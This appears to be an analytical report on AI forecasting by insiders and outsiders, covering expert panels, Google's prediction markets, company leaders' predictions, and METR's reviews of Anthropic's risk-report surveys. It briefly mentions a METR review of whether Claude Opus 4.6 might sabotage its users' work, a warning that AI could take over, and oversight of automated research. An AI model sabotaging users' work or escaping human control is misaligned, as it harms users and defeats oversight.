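Even this scenario underestimated OpenAI's annualized revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. It overestimated progress most on matters closer to AI research, including how much AI speeds up AI development. Lifland and Kokotajlo decided that they had overestimated both the future speed-up and the speed-up in early 2025, when they wrote the scenario.

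### The expert panel since 2025

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asks computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities and dates. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the four professional groups in the first results.

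This is some evidence against a large proximity bias, but the industry group is too broad for a proper test. Suppose a fifth of its members have used unreleased models, and that this raises their forecasts by 10 points. The group's average would then be only 2 points higher, which a survey could easily miss. A bias toward optimism could also go unnoticed if employees' better information made them more cautious on the same question.

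*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' forecasts differed far more between individuals than between professions. About half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions.

On later questions, experts and superforecasters differed only slightly, and the direction of the difference changed. In late 2025, the two groups usually agreed, but where they didn't, experts tended to expect more progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. By spring 2026, superforecasters were expecting faster progress than experts. For example, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*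 (2026) reports forecasts for the stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires 80% success instead of 50%. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

Respondents to the same survey rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who had also taken the first survey nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them. Careful outsiders would have had less reason to move toward the experts' view if the experts had simply been carried away by their own field.

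The panel's early forecasts that can now be scored were mostly too low.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | Median expert: 14% | At least 33%, reached around the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours; superforecaster: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
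| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Median expert: 60% chance | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

The revenue figures and the date of the mathematical result come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. If the September solution holds, that estimate was almost thirty years too late, even though the researchers knew the field well.

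The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The relevant set of LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to what AI could already solve.

Counting only the forecasts that events have already settled can also make forecasters look too pessimistic. If someone predicts a top score of 50% by the end of the year, a model that scores 60% in May proves the forecast too low, but nothing can prove it too high until the year ends. When Todd published his scores in October, forecasts on several of the 2026 questions could have been proved too low but not yet too high. Most of the year had passed by then, so this can explain only part of the pattern.

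Todd, a LEAP panelist, was more optimistic than most of the others but still too cautious. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He explained that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, so he had often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. He had also not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

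By Todd's scoring, superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and their forecasts were only slightly too high. The people closest to AI development tended to give the highest forecasts, as one would expect if proximity bias exists, but for most of this period higher forecasts were also more accurate. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the groups didn't all answer the same questions, so the ranking of the groups is more convincing than the size of the differences between them.

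### Google's bets on its own projects

Experts in these surveys were mostly forecasting the progress of a whole field. People with early access usually judge something they are more closely involved with, such as a product their own company is about to release. Google's internal prediction markets provide better evidence on such judgments, because researchers could compare employees who worked on a project with colleagues who didn't. The markets cover 2005 to 2007, and most of the questions were not about AI.

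Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, studied trades by 1,463 people in Google's internal prediction markets. Cowgill worked at Google and had helped start the markets. Each quarter, Google posted about 25 to 30 questions, such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a project would finish on time. Employees bought and sold shares in the possible answers with play money, which Google later converted into tickets for a prize draw. A share paid one unit if its answer was right, so a price of 0.46 meant that traders put the chance at roughly 46%.

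Traders priced answers that would be good news for Google about 10 percentage points too high. The bias was largest on questions with two possible answers, where the good answer's average price was 46% but its average payout was only about 20%.

This optimism appeared only for the outcomes employees had the most control over, such as finishing a project or opening an office. They were not overly optimistic about demand for Google's products or outside events that affected the company. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) also studied markets at Koch Industries, a manufacturing and oil company, where employees bet on things like commodity prices and elections, and found almost no bias. The clinical investigators in Benjamin and colleagues' survey were likewise most optimistic about finishing on time, which was their responsibility.

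Some of this optimism may come from confusing a goal with a forecast. Google advised its teams to set targets they would meet about 65% of the time. An employee who assumed the company would meet every target would overestimate its success rate by about 35 percentage points, even without thinking Google was especially capable. New employees made the most optimistic bets, particularly on deadlines and demand. Most had come straight from university, so they had little experience of how often companies miss their targets.

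Mood also affected the forecasts. The optimistic bias was about 4 points larger after a day when Google's share price rose by 2% more than usual. The effect was gone a day later, whereas good news about the company's prospects would have had a longer effect. Employees at an AI company might react in the same way to a record test score or a competitor's bad week.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that a project's team members and their friends made about 10% of the trades and were more likely than others to bet on a good result. They didn't make reliable profits, so any knowledge they had of the project didn't make up for their optimism. They may have been overconfident or wanted managers to see a high price for their project.

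Experienced programmers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money, often by betting against the optimists. They knew how Google worked but weren't responsible for the project in question. For AI companies, this suggests asking an experienced engineer on another team, rather than the person in charge of training a model, whether it will be ready on time.

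Employees' collective forecasts could also be pessimistic about their managers' plans. Google failed to hire a senior executive for a new project for six quarters in a row, as traders had correctly expected. An executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Managers then changed the search and filled the job the next quarter.

The optimism faded as traders gained experience and had essentially disappeared by the end of the period. Traders who had done badly were also less likely to keep taking part. Most people who test AI models don't get regular scores on their predictions or have a reason to stop after a run of bad ones.

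Cowgill and colleagues found that opinions spread between people who sat near each other. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an answer, an employee was 12% to 20% more likely to be on the same side of a trade. Employees on different floors agreed no more than employees in different cities. Friendship made little difference once the researchers accounted for seating.

Sitting near each other seems to have made Google employees bet alike. The researchers could distinguish this from like-minded people choosing to sit together because Google moved its US employees to new desks about every 90 days. People's bets resembled those of their current neighbors and of their neighbors from three months earlier, but not those of people who would become their neighbors three months later.

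People who work near each other can influence each other's opinions of a model by sharing facts or just feelings about it. If engineers on the same floor all call a new model a breakthrough, their opinions are not independent evidence. The same is true of testers whom a company picks in the same way. An outside reader can't easily tell how many of the engineers tested the model and how many heard about it from colleagues.

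### How far ahead insiders can see

Insiders could be biased and still worth listening to if they know enough that others don't. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* compares two ways to help an outside safety researcher. One is a job at a leading AI company, with all the private information that usually comes with it. The other is a crystal ball that shows everything the researcher would otherwise know some months from now. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a median guess that the ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job.

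The estimate is for Shlegeris himself, who constantly talks to AI company staff and hears a lot of rumors. A job at an AI company would be worth more to someone who only reads the news. He has low confidence in the figure, although the staff he asked gave a similar one on average. He was also estimating how much the information helps people make AI go well, not how much it improves forecasts.

Some past secrets at AI companies would have been very useful to an outsider trying to predict the next year of AI progress. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text.

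Shlegeris also gave reasons to think the advantage is now small. Competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish them, and even when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it published test results within weeks of giving the model to its staff. Employees learn little about rival companies and sometimes don't know everything about their own. Models that anyone can download aren't far behind the best ones, and they reveal much about how companies train the best ones. Insiders have also failed to predict important developments. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model, was better than most staff at American companies had expected.

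Shlegeris thinks the most valuable private information is about how companies train models to behave safely, what goes wrong, and whether the people in charge can be trusted under pressure, rather than about capabilities. This knowledge could help an employee judge the risks much better than an outsider without improving the employee's forecast of next year's benchmark scores.

The forecasting panel's time-horizon question shows how early access to a test result could help a forecaster. When the institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026, the best published 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had tested Mythos Preview in March but did not publish its result of 3.1 hours until May 8. Anyone who knew that result in April could have seen that AI had almost reached the experts' year-end forecast.

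More recent information helps less when the main uncertainty is about growth. AI Digest's revenue question gave forecasters a total of $4.7 billion, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, partly because the figure for OpenAI was four months old. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the old total and $19.2 billion from the new one. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so using the newer figure would have removed less than a third of that person's error.

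In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. They also point out that the field has too few settled forecasts to show whose judgment to trust.

Private information matters most when it shows that a trend has changed. In November 2026 METR, which had seen internal data from Anthropic, estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

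The outside forecasters behind *AI 2027* responded by moving their dates for AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff much earlier. Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, had previously given only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the forecasters now thought it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. If METR is right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, which the forecasters themselves had graded as too fast.

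Shlegeris's 2.5 months could still be right, since he estimated how long outsiders wait for information, not how much it changes their minds. Information that reaches outsiders only a few months late can still move a forecast by more than a year. He expects the wait to shrink while companies compete closely, but to grow if one pulls ahead by using AI in its own research, because that company would then have less reason to release its best models.

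## Timelines given by AI company leaders and staff, and their record so far

The leaders of AI companies see their next models before almost anyone else, and several have publicly predicted when AI will be able to do certain jobs. Most of these predictions can't be scored because they lack a date or a clear test. A few from 2025 more or less have both, and some of their dates have passed.

### Amodei's forecast about code

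Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known of these forecasts on March 10, 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all" of it.

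The first forecast was due to come true between June and September 2025, but Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code, and wrote that this could eliminate thousands of jobs. But Amodei had said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how its parts should fit together and whether its design was secure. He expected AI to make them more productive until it could do those things too.

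About seven months after the speech, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assessed the forecast, charitably assuming that Amodei had meant only Anthropic's code. It mostly counted lines that staff had merged (added to a shared codebase). Whether the forecast was right depends on how it is interpreted.

| Reading of the forecast | Situation in October 2025 | Verdict |
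|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | AI wrote about 90% | True |
| Merged code across Anthropic | AI wrote about 50% | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that people ran once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly true |
| Code by all professional programmers | Further from 90% than at Anthropic | False |
| All the work of Anthropic's engineers | AI probably made them less than twice as productive | False, but Amodei didn't predict this |

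These estimates come from one researcher, who based them on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. The most natural reading of "the code" in Amodei's forecast is probably code written by all programmers, and on that reading his forecast was far too early.

Redwood Research was more worried by what Amodei said afterward. In September 2025 he put the share of Anthropic's code written by AI at "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said that it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Another Anthropic employee told a conference that the share was 90%. If Redwood Research's estimate is right, both were wrong about a current fact that their company could have checked.

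Amodei's forecast was wrong by months. Redwood Research took "three to six months" to imply a median of about 4.5 months and a 65% chance of success within six. It expected Anthropic to reach 90% after nine to 15 months, which would make Amodei's median 4.5 to 10.5 months too early. A 65% forecast of something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.42 (0.65 squared), which is worse than the score for a 50% forecast.

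The Redwood researcher, who had correctly expected Amodei's forecast to fail, also thought that AI would not fully automate research engineering at the leading company until around the start of 2032. That date may turn out to be much too late, so the researcher's correct prediction about the next six months is limited evidence that this six-year forecast is right.

Amodei's twelve-month forecast is harder to score because he only said that it "may" come true. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work from start to finish. That work includes the design decisions he had left to humans a year earlier, so counting lines of code won't be enough to test this forecast.

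### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream in October 2025, Sam Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes him as saying of the 2028 target, "We may totally fail at this goal."

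On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's sentence in October had not included such a test.

The post gives a lot of evidence that OpenAI's researchers use AI agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of running time per eight-hour day. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a workday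 to the total.

Success rates are better evidence, and they rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction, but does not show how well the system handles tasks that take several days. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

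Altman's forecast of an AI "intern" was probably right by OpenAI's own definition, and he made it eleven months in advance. But the published figures don't show that OpenAI has an intern in the sense of someone who can work on a small project all summer with a weekly meeting. OpenAI also chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, so this is a weaker success than if someone else had graded the forecast.

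### How late leaders' predictions usually are

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions about AI and counted four as missed. Three of the missed predictions came from company leaders: Amodei's about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one that came true was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

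Musk's forecast clearly failed, but the verdict on Altman's is debatable, since businesses were already paying for agents such as Devin in 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It grades them only as right or wrong, so a forecast that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does.

Todd instead measured the delay, in the same comparison that found company leaders slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that events leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. The forecasts above roughly fit this, since OpenAI met its deadline and reaching Amodei's 90% probably took two to three times as long as he had implied.

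The rule is hard to extend to longer forecasts. Altman's goal of an AI researcher by March 2028 was 29 months away when he announced it. If what leaders forecast takes up to three times as long as they promised, the researcher could arrive as late as January 2033. If it arrives up to a year late regardless of the forecast's length, the latest date is March 2029. The record is too short to show which assumption is more accurate.

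In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of two years is large for a forecast of two to four years, though it would be small for one of twenty.

In 2023 Amodei said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. In early 2025 he again gave a timeline of two or three years, but for AI that could match Nobel Prize winners and work alone for weeks. That goal is much harder, so he hadn't simply postponed the first one. Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars are a clearer case of dates moving back, because for about a decade he kept saying that full autonomy was roughly a year away.

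### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's most important forecast, that "powerful AI" would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, is almost due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes the definition of "powerful AI" from an essay by Amodei, who described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, build difficult software from scratch, and use everything on a computer that a remote worker can.

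Amodei was less definite when he spoke for himself. In the March 2025 speech, he expected AI of this kind in two, three or "maybe four years", with 70% or 80% confidence. That range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so it begins about when Anthropic's ends. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the summer of 2027, the company's forecast will have been wrong, but Amodei's own could still prove right until March 2029.

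AI has already met part of the description. Todd reports that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, besides the Millennium Prize Problem it seems to have solved in September. Todd had given that kind of result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, who had also criticized Microsoft's paper on GPT-4, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

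Models still can't do the long independent work that the forecast describes. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was nowhere near replacing its senior researchers. Anyone who scores the forecast next year will therefore have to decide whether "powerful AI" includes a system that proves famous theorems but can't be trusted to do a month-long project on its own. Anthropic will be tempted to say it does, and in October 2025 Redwood Research already worried that the company would be slow to admit a mistake about this date.

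### Why people inside companies expect AI sooner

People at AI companies may give early dates for AGI because they know more, because optimists choose to work there, or because early dates benefit them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says all three apply to company leaders. It describes them as "obviously selected to be bullish" and keen to raise money, but also says they know the most about upcoming models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

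Selection alone can create a large gap between the timelines of AI company staff and those of other people in computing. Suppose that timelines for human-level AI in the field are normally distributed, with a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 10. If the quarter with the shortest timelines go to work at AI companies, their average will be about 7 years (20 minus 1.27 × 10), while the average for everyone else will be about 24. The two groups would be 17 years apart even if no one at a company had seen an unreleased model and no one was exaggerating.

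Surveys of published AI researchers, such as those run by the research group AI Impacts, reduce this problem because they include people who don't work on advanced general systems. In 2023 the median respondent gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2022 respondents expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027. A year later they moved this to 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. The broader group's dates were later but not more accurate, since even a group of optimists can be right if progress is fast.

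In the same surveys, forecasts varied widely with the question. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079. Occupations consist of tasks, so the wording seems to have moved the answers by decades. Most of the gap between a chief executive's date for "AGI" and a professor's date for "full automation" may come from this effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the same questions to people in industry and to other experts, and found no systematic difference between their answers.

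Former employees can help separate the explanations, since they no longer gain much from their old employer's publicity. Daniel Kokotajlo still expected very fast progress after leaving OpenAI, which is evidence that incentives aren't the whole explanation. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had also left, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Working at OpenAI evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same date, although neither of them could see its latest models by then.

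Incentives probably affect what leaders say in public more than what they believe. An early date can attract investors and also support a policy. In the speech that included his forecast about code, Amodei called controls on exports of advanced chips "quite essential", and such controls matter more if powerful AI is close. Redwood Research gives little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks but believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more people check those before publication. However, incentives don't always lead to inflated forecasts. OpenAI's revenue forecasts for 2023 were far too low even though it was raising money at the time.

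### The revisions of November 2026

Outside forecasters have recently moved toward the insiders' dates. The best-documented changes are those of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that the group's timelines had become a bit longer, the Irish Examiner reported in January 2026. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

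*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the forecasts became only slightly shorter in August. The forecasters revised them much more on November 10, after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, and made 2027 the likely year for AI that can replace a company's human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report later implied.

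Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several methods, whose central estimates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from their full model, after they discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The latest came from extending the trend in people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. People tend to overstate this speedup, but the method can still give a late date if the reported speedup grows slowly.

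Others changed their forecasts in the same month. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that AI might take over within six to 12 months. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Forecasts can move this far because they depend heavily on how quickly progress is accelerating. A goal that is 24 months away at today's pace is only about 15 months away if the pace doubles every year, and about 11.5 months away if it doubles every six months. An observer with a few months of noisy data could easily confuse these cases.

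### Have outsiders confirmed the insiders' view?

These revisions aren't all independent confirmation that the companies were right, because some rely on data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source, and METR had studied Anthropic's internal data. Another of their methods extends a chart that Anthropic published about how much of its research AI has automated. If Anthropic's information is misleading, several of their methods will be wrong together. Outside forecasters also read and interview one another, so some of their agreement may come from influencing each other.

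The revisions are still some evidence, because METR could have found no speed-up in the data. Its report makes Anthropic's account of its current pace more credible, but adds less support for any particular date, since the forecasters had to extrapolate from that pace themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, argues that outside forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing, and he asks why anyone needed METR to confirm it. He is partly right, but people had learned from Amodei's remarks about code to doubt companies' descriptions of their own progress. It was reasonable to wait for an outside check, even if it made the forecasters late.

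Mowshowitz also thinks that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. If he is right, outsiders may have been too slow to believe the companies and then overcorrected in a single month.

### Forecasts that are still open

Only events can settle whether the insiders' dates were right, and most of the important dates haven't arrived.

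| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Due |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most or all of software engineers' work | Amodei, January 2026 | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Powerful AI | Anthropic, 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields | Amodei, March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| AI that can replace a company's human researchers | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | End of 2027 |
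| "A legitimate AI researcher" | Altman, October 2025 | March 2028 |
| Superhuman AI | Sentinel, November 2026 | About 2028 |
| AI that does things humans can't | Altman, late 2025 | 2030 |
| AGI | Karpathy, October 2025 | About 2035 |

Some of these forecasts will be hard to score even then. Fortune reported that Altman told a German newspaper he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". A model that solves problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades arguably meets that description already. The AI Futures Project's forecast is clearer because it describes a choice a company could face between its human researchers and its AI.

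OpenAI could make its next deadline much more informative by publishing a test for "a legitimate AI researcher" well before March 2028. The test would have to state how long the projects are, how much human help the system may have and who judges the results.

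## Staff judgments in AI companies' risk assessments

AI companies use staff opinions to judge how dangerous a model is. Underestimating a model in these assessments can do more harm than overestimating it in a forecast, which usually just means getting a date wrong. Anthropic has relied openly on staff opinions in its assessments since late 2025, when its automated tests stopped being much help.

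Anthropic had used those tests to rule out automated research and development (R&D), meaning AI that could do scientific research largely by itself. Such AI might advance weapons research, or AI itself, faster than people could make it safe. A test can rule this out only while models fail it. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a model that barely passes from a far more capable one. Anthropic needed other evidence of what its models couldn't do, so it asked employees who used them.

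### From a survey question to a finding of low risk

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. According to *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it also reported that heavy users of the model estimated a median productivity gain of two times and a mean of more than three, which shows that a few people gave much higher answers than the rest. The post quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that the numbers were inflated. Wijk also complained that the card gave very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research. If the staff's estimates were accurate, there was more reason to worry about such an acceleration.

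In its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level (L4) Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. From this result, Anthropic argued in several steps in its risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D was very low. In its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected to every step.

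| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's objection |
|---|---|
| No respondent believes Opus 4.6 can replace an entry-level researcher | The lowest possible answer covered any chance below 50% |
| So the model is not close to fully automating AI research | Staff may be poor judges, especially of what better tools could get out of a model they have hardly used |
| AI research is an early sign of automation in other sciences | This is likely, but the report gives no argument or evidence for it |
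| So the risk from automated R&D is very low | AI could greatly speed up research while humans still choose its direction |

Respondents who thought the chance was tiny could not say so, because the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 2% would have given the same answers as sixteen who each put it at 45%. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

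The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and the opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording a minor problem.

Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent them direct messages and concluded that they had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold", or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. But questioning only the people with high answers can bias a survey even if every conversation is fair. If a fifth of each group had misread the question, that would be one of the five and about two of the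 other eleven. The follow-up would correct the one answer that was too high and leave the two that were too low.

One of the five never directly answered the key question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant problem. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one didn't answer. The missing answer mattered because Anthropic had claimed that nobody believed the model met the threshold, and a single yes would have made that false.

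The sample was also small. If 17% of eligible employees believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

The same survey asked about productivity. Reported gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. A reader who posted these figures under Redwood Research's article on the Mythos Preview poll compared them with the poll's fourfold result and concluded that Mythos was 59% better (4 divided by 2.52). That probably understates the rise in reported gains, because the 152% seems to be an ordinary mean, and very high answers raise an ordinary mean more than they raise the averages behind the fourfold figure.

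METR doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because developers in its 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. That error would make a model look more useful than it is. The wording and follow-up in Anthropic's survey could have made the same model look less capable than it was. These errors affect different questions, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

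METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed mainly because of its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found both helpful but not sufficient.

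A company deciding whether to release a model can't draw on months of public use. In a separate review of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR also wrote that weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident. A company that keeps a model for its own staff never gets this kind of evidence.

When METR tested GPT-5 before release, OpenAI used statements from its staff to support an outside measurement rather than replace one. It answered an "assurance checklist" that METR had drawn up, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. When OpenAI announced its AI research intern in September 2026, it relied mostly on records of what its agents had done. Neither case depended on asking users how capable the model seemed, though METR still had to trust OpenAI's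 answers, and OpenAI chose which records to publish.

### What Anthropic published in August and what METR found

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. As the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted, the company kept the risk from automated R&D at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. By then Anthropic's safety policy also had a threshold for faster progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause of the increase.

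In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its main codebases and that AI was making its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor ...", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

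The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the uncertainty. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, for example, there is a 46% chance that the true factor is above two. Anthropic would have put the chance lower because it thought its estimate was probably too high, but readers of the public report couldn't tell that the company considered a factor above two plausible.

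METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

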